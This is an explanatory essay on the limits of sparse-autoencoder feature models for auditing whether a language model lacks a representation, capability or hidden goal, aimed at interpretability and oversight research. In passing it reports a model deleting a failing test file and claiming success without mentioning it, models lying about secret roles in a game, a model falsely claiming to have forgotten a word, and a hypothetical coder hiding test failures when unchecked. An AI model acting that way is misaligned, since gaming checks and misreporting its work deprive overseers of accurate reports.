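# Can a simplified feature model show that a neural network lacks a capability or a goal?

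## What is a feature model of a network, and what does it leave out?

A feature model is a simplified and always incomplete description of a neural network. It lists properties that the network's internal activity seems to track, such as "text about the Golden Gate Bridge" or "bug in a piece of code", and describes the network's behavior in terms of those properties. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, build these lists to explain behavior. Developers have also begun to use them in safety checks. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, named features among its practical tools for the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

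Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users. She searches the list of features for any labeled "deception", runs the model on the conversations that worry her, and finds that none of those features is active. Her client wants to know whether anything in the model represented deception in those conversations. Saying that nothing did is a much larger claim than saying that the labeled features were inactive.

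Something close to this happened during the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, described in the model's system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the release. During training, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Among the active features, the auditors found one related to self-aware rule breaking and others that suggested the action might be illegal or harmful, but none for awareness of a grader. They also used an activation verbalizer, which turns internal activity into short English phrases, and its phrases referred to grading on roughly 10% of the tokens. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer's result and suspected that its feature list was too small. That seems right, since the prompt had mentioned a reward for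 passing tests, though Anthropic did not test whether any grader awareness affected the output. Without the verbalizer, the auditors would have found no feature for grader awareness and had nothing to check that result against.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input and adds its own output, so the residual stream at a given depth is the sum of all the earlier outputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) worked on the residual stream halfway through the network. They chose it partly because,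 if several early layers each compute part of a property, the sum combines those parts. This approach still misses properties that later layers help to represent, which they consider a fundamental difficulty.

Researchers look for directions in a network's activations, because the individual numbers are mostly not worth reading one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A network represents several features at once by adding their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

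The hypothesis has a weak version, that some concepts take this form, and a strong version, that all of them do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find good support for the weak version and cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models. Explaining one behavior with one feature requires only the weak version, but an auditor who searches directions and wants to conclude that a concept is absent from the network needs something much closer to the strong version.

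There is also the matter of how many directions to expect. One might think a space with 1,000 dimensions could hold at most 1,000 features. Elhage and colleagues showed otherwise in very small networks, which had to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were active most of the time kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (rarely active), the network packed extra ones into the same two dimensions, which is called superposition and which caused some interference between them. Superposition depends on the network's ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, since a purely linear version never stored more features than it had dimensions.

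So the size of the space doesn't usefully limit the number of features, and nobody can tell by counting whether a list of them is complete. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and didn't know how they would tell if they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few entries at a time. The encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

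$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then adds up the active features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\text{SAE}(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize the average, over many activations, of

$$\lVert x - \text{SAE}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The squared distance on the left is the reconstruction loss, which is lower when the rebuilt activation is more accurate. The sum on the right is the sparsity penalty, which is lower when fewer features are active and they are active more weakly. $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the SAE could lower the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, with no change in the rebuilt activation. Templeton and colleagues used this version of the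 penalty. Others penalize the number of active features instead. *Mood Matters* (2026) gives that form and cautions that some learned features have no clear interpretation.

For example, suppose activations have three dimensions and the dictionary holds three features, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8, 0)$. All three directions lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, so this is a small case of superposition. The encoder weights equal the directions, each bias $b_i$ is $-0.5$, and $c$ is zero. The input is the activation $x = (3, 2, 1)$.

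- Feature 1: $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$.
- Feature 2: $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$.
- Feature 3: $-1.8 - 1.6 - 0.5 = -3.9$, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The rebuilt activation is $2.5\,d_1 + 1.5\,d_2 = (2.5, 1.5, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $1.5 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.9$. What the SAE failed to rebuild is the reconstruction error $e$, and by definition

$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + e$$

Here $e = (0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The first two entries are 0.5 because the SAE found those features but undershoots their values. Real SAEs with this kind of penalty also undershoot, which the literature calls shrinkage. The third entry is 1 because no feature in the dictionary points along that coordinate. Anything the network stores there ends up entirely in $e$.

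The usual summary of how well an SAE does is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the rebuilt versions reproduce:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert e\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. If $\bar{x}$ is zero, the activation above scores $1 - 1.5/14$, or about 89%, which sounds fine. But change the third coordinate from $1$ to $-1$. The same two features come on at the same strengths, the squared error is still 1.5, and the score is still 89%. A later layer that responds to the sign of the third coordinate would now do the opposite of what it did before, and the feature model gives one description for both cases.

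The three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% in $e$. That percentage measures only the size of $e$, not whether it is noise or more linear features that the SAE did not learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that a significant portion of $e$ consists of such features.

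### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered directions without labels. To label one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. For feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly all of these inputs mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. People can't label millions of features by hand, so a language model usually reads the inputs and writes the labels.

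Templeton and colleagues checked a handful of labels further. They had another model score how well the text fitted the label for roughly 1,000 activations per feature. They also forced features to unnatural strengths, and with the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. These checks are good evidence that the concept is present when the feature is active. An auditor whose search finds nothing needs evidence of the converse, that the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues said this was harder to quantify, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept and because a feature may stand for something narrower than its label suggests. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the "presence or absence of a single concept", but the evidence behind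 most labels concerns only presence.

Labels also depend on who reads which examples. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. They also note that people can find plausible interpretations even for arbitrary directions. Filtering the labeled features can leave out more information. In *SAFER* (2025), which studies the models that score answers during training, GPT-4o rates candidate features for relevance to safety, and only those with the top score of 5 are labeled "safety-related". A feature that scores 4 stays in the dictionary but is missing from the safety list.

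### Four ways to miss a target

Even if the network represents deception, or whatever else the auditor is looking for, it can be missing from her results in at least four ways.

The SAE may never have learned a feature for a concept the model uses. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every borough of London, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rarity explains much of this gap. They estimate that a dictionary needs roughly a billion working features before it has one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The choice of training text matters too. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. SAEs could plausibly miss concepts about a model's own situation, such as being graded, for similar reasons.

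A feature can also be in the dictionary under an unexpected name. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so. One feature active just before that answer was labeled as internal conflicts and dilemmas, so a search for "deception" would have missed it. When they turned this feature up, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget.

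*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) came nearer to the auditor's situation by testing 38 models in a party game. Each model held a secret role and could win most easily by denying it, and every model lied at least once. In Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, features with labels like "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, turning features with deception labels up or down did not stop the lying, although the same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The preprint describes its results as preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model, and its prompt told the models to play ruthlessly. It suggests that the labels may be wrong, or that the computation may be spread too widely for single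 features to capture. Some labels may also be accurate but not apply to the game, since a feature for misinformation in the news would not be expected to respond to a party game.

The third possibility is that a concept is spread across several features. A larger dictionary tends to split features, so one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet became eleven in the largest. It can also make a feature miss cases it should cover. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a feature for words beginning with "e" that stays off for "elephant" because the elephant feature already includes the first letter. A concept without its own feature may still be recoverable from a combination, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. DeLeeuw and colleagues report something similar for 149 prompts about insider trading, where the overall pattern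 of features separated the cases in which Llama made the illegal trade from those in which it refused. The top features they list concern things like securities regulation and trade execution code, and none has deception in its label, so the pattern may partly reflect how the prompts were worded.

The remaining targets are present only in $e$. This case overlaps heavily with the missing boroughs, because an unlearned feature usually leaves a trace in $e$ too. A larger dictionary would presumably find more boroughs, but it may not help with structure that lacks the form an SAE assumes, where a property is a single direction and its strength is a length. Elhage and colleagues suspect that networks make little use of such structure because it is inefficient. Templeton and colleagues find at least some variants quite plausible, such as features that occupy curved surfaces instead of lines. Growing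 the dictionary until $e$ vanishes wouldn't work either because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, it would end up with one feature per data point and would no longer be an interpretation.

### Not mentioning the error, and setting it to zero

Philosophers of science distinguish abstraction, which leaves something out without making any claim about it, from idealization, which deliberately simplifies by treating something false of the target as if it were true. Describing a ball by its mass and speed but not its color is an abstraction, while computing its path as though there were no air is an idealization. In the worked example, "features 1 and 2 were active, at 2.5 and 1.5" is an abstraction, because it is true whatever $e$ contains. "The activation is $2.5\,d_1 + 1.5\,d_2$" is an idealization, because it sets $e$ to zero when $e$ is $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. Interpretability researchers do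 both. Some trace a computation through features and keep an "error node" for everything the features miss, which stays in the diagram unexplained. Others replace the real activation with the rebuilt one and run the network on that, which amounts to computing with $e = 0$.

The auditor's modest report, that no deception feature was active, requires only abstraction. Her larger one also requires a completeness premise, that whatever is missing from the feature model is either absent from the network or doesn't matter. The crudest way to get part of that premise is to set $e$ to zero, but she would still have to trust the labels and rule out a target spread over many features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Every feature model so far is incomplete,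 though some still explain much of the behavior they cover. Can such a model also support the claim that a network has no representation of deception, or no hidden goal, when either could be in the part the model leaves out?

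## What does it mean to say that a network lacks a representation, a capability or a goal?

An auditor who reports that a model "has no representation of deception" could mean at least five things, and some of them are far easier to establish than others. Let $Y$ stand for the property she is looking for, such as whether the model's current answer is deceptive. Her report could mean that:

- the activations contain no information about $Y$;
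- no probe of some stated kind can read $Y$ off the activations, where a probe is a simple classifier that researchers train for this purpose;
- no internal variable both carries $Y$ and affects what the network does;
- the SAE's dictionary has no feature for $Y$;
- none of the model's behavior depends on $Y$.

Searching a feature list tests the claim about the dictionary. Her client mostly cares about behavior.

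### Information, and information a probe can use

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ beforehand and $H(Y \mid x)$ is what remains once someone knows the activation $x$, the mutual information between them is

$$I(x; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid x)$$

It is zero only when $x$ and $Y$ are statistically independent, so even an observer with unlimited computing power could not guess $Y$ any better after seeing $x$.

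The mutual information is almost never zero for a property worth auditing. A network computes its activations from the text, and $Y$ usually correlates with something in the text. If deceptive answers are more common in long conversations, or in ones about money, then an activation that carries length or topic also carries some information about deception. The network would have to erase every such correlate to bring the mutual information to zero. However, if every conversation in the test set is honest, the mutual information is zero for any model, because $Y$ never varies and $H(Y)$ is therefore zero.

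Showing that information is present doesn't establish much either. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't. So Xu and colleagues define a quantity that depends on who is looking. Choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for example all linear probes, each free to ignore the activation if it doesn't help. Let $f[x](Y)$ be the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true value of $Y$ after seeing $x$, and $f[\varnothing](Y)$ the probability it gives without seeing anything. Then

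$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid x) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid x)$$

The infimum is the best score that any predictor in the class can reach or approach. The last line, the usable information, is how much that best score improves when the predictors receive $x$ as input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

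A very small network shows how much mutual information and usable information can differ. Its first layer has two entries, $a$ and $b$, each independently equal to $1$ or $-1$ with even odds. Let $Y$ be whether the two signs match. Together, $a$ and $b$ determine $Y$, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe computes a score $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and turns it into a probability. The two matching cases have scores $w_1 + w_2 + c$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + c$, which average to $c$. The two mismatched cases also average to $c$. No choice of weights separates these averages, so the probe does best by setting both weights to zero and answering 50% every time. Its usable information is 0 bits. (A straight line can still put three of the four cases on the correct side, so a probe scored on accuracy could reach 75%. Scored on probabilities, it loses more on the fourth case than it gains on the other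 three.) A probe that can multiply $a$ by $b$ recovers the whole bit.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information about a property but little usable information, if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form. "Not readable" therefore has a definite meaning only once the auditor names the class of probes. For a yes-or-no property, widening the class never reduces the usable information, provided each class includes a probe that always predicts the base rate. Failure with linear probes is a weaker result than failure with small neural networks, and neither shows that the mutual information is zero.

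The claim about probes has a practical advantage, which is that data can support it. Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions. For a limited class, Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ from $n$ examples satisfies

$$\left| I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}} \right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

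with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. Here $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the class can fit pure noise, which typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four times as many examples roughly halve the bound. An auditor with enough labeled cases, some deceptive and some honest, could thus say with stated confidence that linear probes get almost nothing about deception from a given layer, on inputs like the ones she sampled. The theorem assumes that she has found the best probe in the class, so a badly trained probe can still mislead her. Concept erasure, which edits activations so that linear probes can't recover a chosen property, tries to make this kind of claim true on purpose.

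### Carrying a property and using it

The little network also has a second layer, which computes

$$m = \text{ReLU}(a + b) + \text{ReLU}(-a - b)$$

The value $m$ equals 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't, and the network then prints "same" or "different". A linear probe on $m$ recovers the whole bit that linear probes on the first layer could not read. By the data processing inequality, no computation on $x$ can increase its mutual information with $Y$. But Xu and colleagues show that computation can increase usable information. For instance, decrypting a message makes its contents easier to use for prediction. The network's only task is to report whether the signs match, yet an auditor who probes only its first layer would report that it has no readable representation of matching signs.

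A property can also be readable from a network's activations without affecting its output. For example, we can add a third entry $u$ to the first layer, equal to 1 when the input text is deceptive, and set all its outgoing weights to zero. A linear probe can then detect deception perfectly from $u$, but ablating $u$ (setting it to zero) doesn't change the output.

Philosophers usually reserve the word "representation" for something that has a function. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, relies on Fred Dretske's account, which requires an internal state both to carry information about a property and to have the function of carrying it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire reliably causes it, but smoke doesn't represent fire because it has no such function. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*,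 use a similar definition, on which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behavior. By that standard, $m$ represents matching signs and $u$ represents nothing, however well a probe performs on it.

Williams and colleagues also distinguish two senses of "feature": the vehicle, which is the internal direction that does the encoding, and the content, which is the property it encodes. "There is no deception feature" can therefore mean that no direction in a given dictionary encodes deception, or that the network doesn't represent deception at all. Searching the dictionary gives direct evidence about the first claim. But the dictionary's contents depend partly on the size the researchers chose, since a larger dictionary splits features more finely. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network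 has one true list of parts, and suggest judging each decomposition by how well it serves a purpose. If they are right, a claim that a network has no feature for $Y$ is always relative to a dictionary.

Some of the five claims imply others. If a layer has no information about $Y$, then no class of probes can read $Y$ there, and no variable or feature at that layer can track it. If a class of probes includes the SAE's own encoder and no probe in the class can read $Y$, then no SAE feature tracks $Y$. But the lack of an SAE feature for $Y$ does not imply that probes can't read it. In the worked example of the previous section, the third coordinate of the activation had no feature in the dictionary, yet a linear probe could have read it and a later layer could have acted on it.

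Even when a layer has no information about $Y$, the network's behavior can still depend on $Y$. If the property is instead "$a$ is positive", then $m$ in the second layer has no information about it, because $b$ is random and $m$ is equally likely to be 2 or 0 whether $a$ is positive or negative. But flipping $a$ while holding $b$ fixed always changes the output. $m$ reveals the sign of $a$ only to someone who also knows $b$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* has a quantity for this, the usable information that a representation adds beyond some other variable, and here it is the full bit. An auditor who tests one property at a time can miss this kind of dependence.

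### Capabilities and goals are dispositions

Capabilities and goals are dispositions, or facts about what a model would do in given circumstances. A model has a capability if it would succeed at some task under suitable conditions. It has a goal, at least in the sense that matters to someone relying on it, if it tends to act to bring about some outcome across a range of situations. Neither has to correspond to anything active in the network when someone inspects it, just as sugar is soluble even when dry.

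For capabilities, the pocket calculator is a good example. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, used it in his essay *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982) to separate three kinds of representation, which Spitzer sets out:

- An explicit representation is a physical item in the system, with a meaning, that the system can read and use. Calculators have these for the numbers that the user types in, for the answer and for some results along the way.
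- An implicit representation is whatever follows logically from the explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.
- A tacit representation is built into how the system works. The calculator adds correctly because engineers designed its circuits to conform to arithmetic, and it never looks up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4.

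Spitzer contrasts this calculator with one that works from a lookup table. Both give the same answer to 2 + 2, but only the second has an explicit entry for it. An auditor who searched the first calculator for stored sums would find none, and would be wrong to conclude that it can't add.

Dennett had made the corresponding point about goals in *A Cure for the Common Code?*, his review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975). A designer of chess programs told Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the program's explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes the passage.

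Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, recounts a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Cummins about how this could happen. The program might prefer to move low-value pieces first and also prefer aggressive moves. Early in the game, low-value pieces have few aggressive moves, so the high-value pieces tend to come out.

For example, the program could give a move 5 points for every enemy piece that the moved piece would then attack, and subtract the moved piece's usual value (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 9 for the queen). Suppose each side has opened by moving its king's pawn forward two squares, and it is White's turn.

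- The best pawn moves attack one enemy piece and score $5 - 1 = 4$.
- The best knight and bishop moves also attack one, and score $5 - 3 = 2$.
- Moving the queen out to the edge of the board attacks three pawns at once and scores $15 - 9 = 6$.

So the queen comes out on the second move. The rule contains nothing about timing, and its only entry about the queen counts against moving her. The program's behavior shows the goal "get the queen out early", but no internal variable carries it. A feature list could therefore include every variable the program uses, such as piece values, attacked squares and scores, and still have no entry for that goal.

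Lewis Smith applies this argument to interpretability research in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith, then a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong version, which holds that all or nearly all features are directions. Smith also doubts that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If both assumptions were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. Smith thinks that successful examples, however many, support only the weak version. A proposal to list every feature and check that each is safe could therefore miss a goal, because even a finished list would omit one that was tacit, as in the chess program. Smith's biological example is a bacterium, whose many separate behaviors together serve its reproductive fitness although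 nothing in the cell stands for fitness.

The argument seems right about lists, but it doesn't extend to every kind of internal evidence. Someone with the chess program's full scoring rule, not just the names of its variables, could work out that the queen would come out early. The goal isn't on the list of parts, but it follows from how they work together. Nobody can do that calculation by hand for a network with billions of weights.

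One could also object that "tacit goal" is too loose. Chandler complains that Dennett never properly defined "tacit", and proposes that a system tacitly desires an outcome when some trait has the function of producing it and no internal state has the function of activating that trait. This definition would exclude side effects, and a chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early, where opponents can chase it, looks like one. Chandler avoids this problem by supposing that the designers intended the habit. The distinction between functions and side effects matters less to an auditor than to a philosopher, because a model that reliably misleads its users is a problem whether or not misleading them is the function of any of its traits.

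Conversely, a model can represent deception well and have no tendency to deceive. Suppose a model reads a novel about a con artist and answers the question "Who lied to the widow?" To answer well, it probably needs some variable that tracks which characters are lying. A probe could read that variable, a dictionary might have a feature for it, and ablating it would make the answer worse. These tests would show that the model represents deception, but it has only used that representation to understand a story. Evidence that it has the goal of deceiving would have to show how it uses the variable when it decides what to tell its own users.

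### Does a strategic goal need explicit variables?

Unlike the simple habit of bringing out a queen, the goals that worry auditors involve planning, such as misleading a user only when the user can't check. There is a serious argument that planning leaves explicit traces. Fodor's slogan for the general view, which Chandler quotes, was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The standard reply to the chess example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes rules from data. No computer can represent all its rules explicitly, because some must be wired in. But the data that the rules operate on must be explicit, since a rule can't manipulate something that isn't there. Dennett's program had explicit representations of the board and the pieces.

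The nearest counterexamples come from animals and robots. Spitzer describes how a female cricket finds a mate by his song, apparently without an internal map. Her tracheal tube is tuned to the frequency of her own species, and each burst of song makes her briefly turn and walk, so she corrects her course until she reaches him. Spitzer also discusses Rodney Brooks's robots, which moved around real rooms using layers of simple controllers, with no central model of the world or of their own intentions. These cases refute the idea that all purposeful behavior needs explicit representation. They do little to refute the claim about planning, because both systems respond directly to what they sense. The cricket's method, for example, works only because males sing at the right frequency and keep repeating the song. Neither system has to work out what someone else believes.

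We can test the claim about planning on two imaginary coding models. One never mentions failed tests. The other mentions them when the user is likely to run the tests and hides them otherwise. The first model needs no variable for hiding failures, since leaving them out can be fixed in its weights. The second model's weights are the same in both situations, so if its later layers received the same activations in both, they would give the same probabilities for every possible answer. Because its answers differ systematically, something in the activations must differ too. So Fodor's side is right that when a plan depends on some fact about the situation, the network must carry something that varies with that fact.

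That is less than an auditor would want, partly because the variable may be a proxy. The second model might respond to the phrase "I'll run this later" and have no general representation of a user who checks. A search for "awareness of being checked" could then find nothing. Linear probes might also be unable to read the variable, just as they can't read whether the signs match in the first layer of the small network.

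The other reason is that a model may have the same goal in every conversation. The goal then has zero entropy across the activations an auditor could collect from that model, so those activations can't carry any information about it, and no probe could learn to detect it by comparing conversations. The goal could be entirely in the weights, like the preference for aggressive moves. Goals that come from the prompt can vary, so a model that has to play a secret role in one game and an open one in the next must carry the role in its activations, or it couldn't act on it. An auditor could also get variation by comparing a model that has a fixed goal with one that lacks it, but this requires having both models.

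Smith's example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess partly by searching through possible continuations, fits this division. If it chooses one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, it must have some explicit record of the choice, but it may not represent the reason anywhere. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, and uses the example only to show that planning without an explicit reason is possible. These examples don't show how often trained language models have goals of this sort, which is an empirical question.

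An auditor looking for a strategic goal is therefore more likely to find representations of the situational facts the goal depends on than a representation of the goal itself. The table lists what each claim of absence would require.

| Claim | What would make it true | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain no information about $Y$ | $Y$ and the activations are statistically independent over the inputs in question | One probe that predicts $Y$ refutes it. Failed probes can't establish it, since a stronger one might succeed |
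| Probes of a stated class can't read $Y$ | The best probe in the class predicts $Y$ no better with the activations than without them | Well-trained probes and enough labeled examples in which $Y$ varies, at every layer the claim covers |
| No internal variable carries $Y$ and affects the output | No component, or combination of components, does both | Ablating or editing the candidates. Candidates that nobody thought of remain untested |
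| The dictionary has no feature for $Y$ | No entry in that dictionary tracks $Y$ | The activity of the entries on known cases of $Y$, and not only their labels |
| No behavior depends on $Y$ | The output stays the same whenever $Y$ changes and everything else stays fixed | Pairs of inputs that differ only in $Y$, including pairs that vary other properties alongside it |
| The model lacks a capability | It would fail at the task under every prompt and tool that the claim covers | Determined attempts to get it to succeed. Internal searches help only if the task needs a variable they could find |
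| The model lacks a goal | It has no tendency to bring about the outcome across the situations that the claim covers | Behavior in varied situations, especially where the outcome conflicts with the model's instructions, and searches for the facts a plan would depend on |

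## Does a simplified model that supports claims of presence also support claims of absence?

A simplified model that supports claims of presence doesn't support claims of absence without a further premise. One example is enough to show that a network represents something, but a claim that the network doesn't represent it applies to the whole network, including the part the feature model leaves out. Scale models of airplanes have the same limitation. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, describes how engineers test a small model in a wind tunnel and infer how the real airplane will behave, provided the two are similar enough in things like the geometry of their wings. Such a model usually has no seats. Even if it predicts lift well, its lack of seats isn't evidence that the airplane has none, because the builders would have left them out either way.

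### The argument

Let $L$ be the parts of the network that the feature model lists, $N$ all the parts of the network, and $R(i, Y)$ the statement that part $i$ represents the property $Y$. Then the two kinds of claim are

$$\text{presence: } \exists i \in L,\ R(i, Y) \qquad\qquad \text{absence: } \forall i \in N,\ \neg R(i, Y)$$

Everything in $L$ is also in $N$, so an auditor who finds one example on the list has found one in the network. If she goes through the whole list and finds none, she still knows nothing about the parts that are in $N$ but not in $L$. Written out in full, the argument is:

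1. A positive explanation has the form "the network did $B$ because these features were active". It is true if the features were active and produced $B$, whatever else the network contains.
2. A claim of absence has the form "nothing in the network represents $Y$". It is true only if the omitted part doesn't represent $Y$ either.
3. The usual evidence for a feature model is that it reproduces most of the variation in the activations, that it predicts the network's outputs on test inputs, and that turning its features up or down changes the behavior as expected. A network whose omitted part represents $Y$ could produce all of this evidence.
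4. So this evidence can establish the explanation without establishing the claim of absence.
5. Getting from the feature model to the claim of absence takes a completeness premise, that whatever is missing from the feature model is either absent from the network or doesn't matter.
6. The completeness premise therefore needs evidence of its own.

A search that finds no sign of a capability or goal can make its absence more likely, though it does not prove it. How much more likely depends on how often such searches find capabilities or goals that are present.

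This argument doesn't rule out claims of absence, since scientists often have good reason to deny that something exists even when their theories are incomplete. In 1780, astronomers knew of only six planets but could predict eclipses years ahead. They had good reason to deny that an unknown planet as big as Jupiter orbited between the Earth and Mars, because it would have been bright and would have pulled both planets visibly off course. They had no such reason to deny that there was a seventh planet far beyond Saturn, and William Herschel found Uranus the following year. They could rule out the nearby planet because they had a completeness premise limited to one kind of object, that they would have noticed such a planet if it were there. An auditor needs an equivalent premise for deception, which is much less than a complete account of the network.

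### When a missing entry means no

Computer scientists faced the same inference in the 1970s, when they had to decide how a database should answer a question about something it had no entry for. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) considers an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse will conclude that it doesn't fly that route. This conclusion relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats a positive fact as false if the database doesn't prove it. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry doesn't settle whether the flight flies that route.

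Reiter's example has four teachers, $a$ to $d$, and three students, $A$ to $C$. The database records that $a$ teaches $A$ and $B$, that $b$ teaches $B$, and that $c$ teaches $C$. If a user asks who does not teach $B$, the open-world answer is an empty list, since the database has no record of anyone not teaching $B$. The closed-world answer is $c$ and $d$, which is what most people would expect. To get such answers for every student under the open-world assumption, someone would have to enter all eight negative facts, and in larger databases the negative facts usually far outnumber the positive ones. Leaving them out saves work, but Reiter warns that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If the school didn't know whether $a$ teaches $C$, the database would answer without evidence that $a$ doesn't.

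The closed-world assumption is safe for an airline because the airline decides which flights to run and sells tickets from the same list, so any flight that exists is almost certainly on record. An SAE's dictionary has no such link to the network's concepts, and it can omit a rare one while barely increasing the training loss. An auditor who applied the assumption to Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would have concluded that the model does not represent the London boroughs missing from it.

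*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) separates the closed-world assumption from domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. An auditor who concludes from a list of features that a network has no deception needs both. She has to assume that listed features without a deception label have nothing to do with deception, and that the network has no features beyond those listed. The internal-conflicts feature that preceded Claude 3 Sonnet's false claim to have forgotten a word is a counterexample to the first assumption, and the boroughs missing from the feature list are counterexamples to the second.

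It is also unclear what a complete list of features would be, whereas a complete list of flights is easy to define. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that Anthropic's researchers call their dictionaries incomplete without saying precisely what a complete set of features would be. Larger dictionaries keep splitting features, so there may be no natural point at which a list is complete. This is another reason for an auditor to aim for completeness about one property. If a database lists every flight but has patchy information about meals, a missing flight entry shows that there is no such flight, but a missing meal entry doesn't show that the flight serves no meal.

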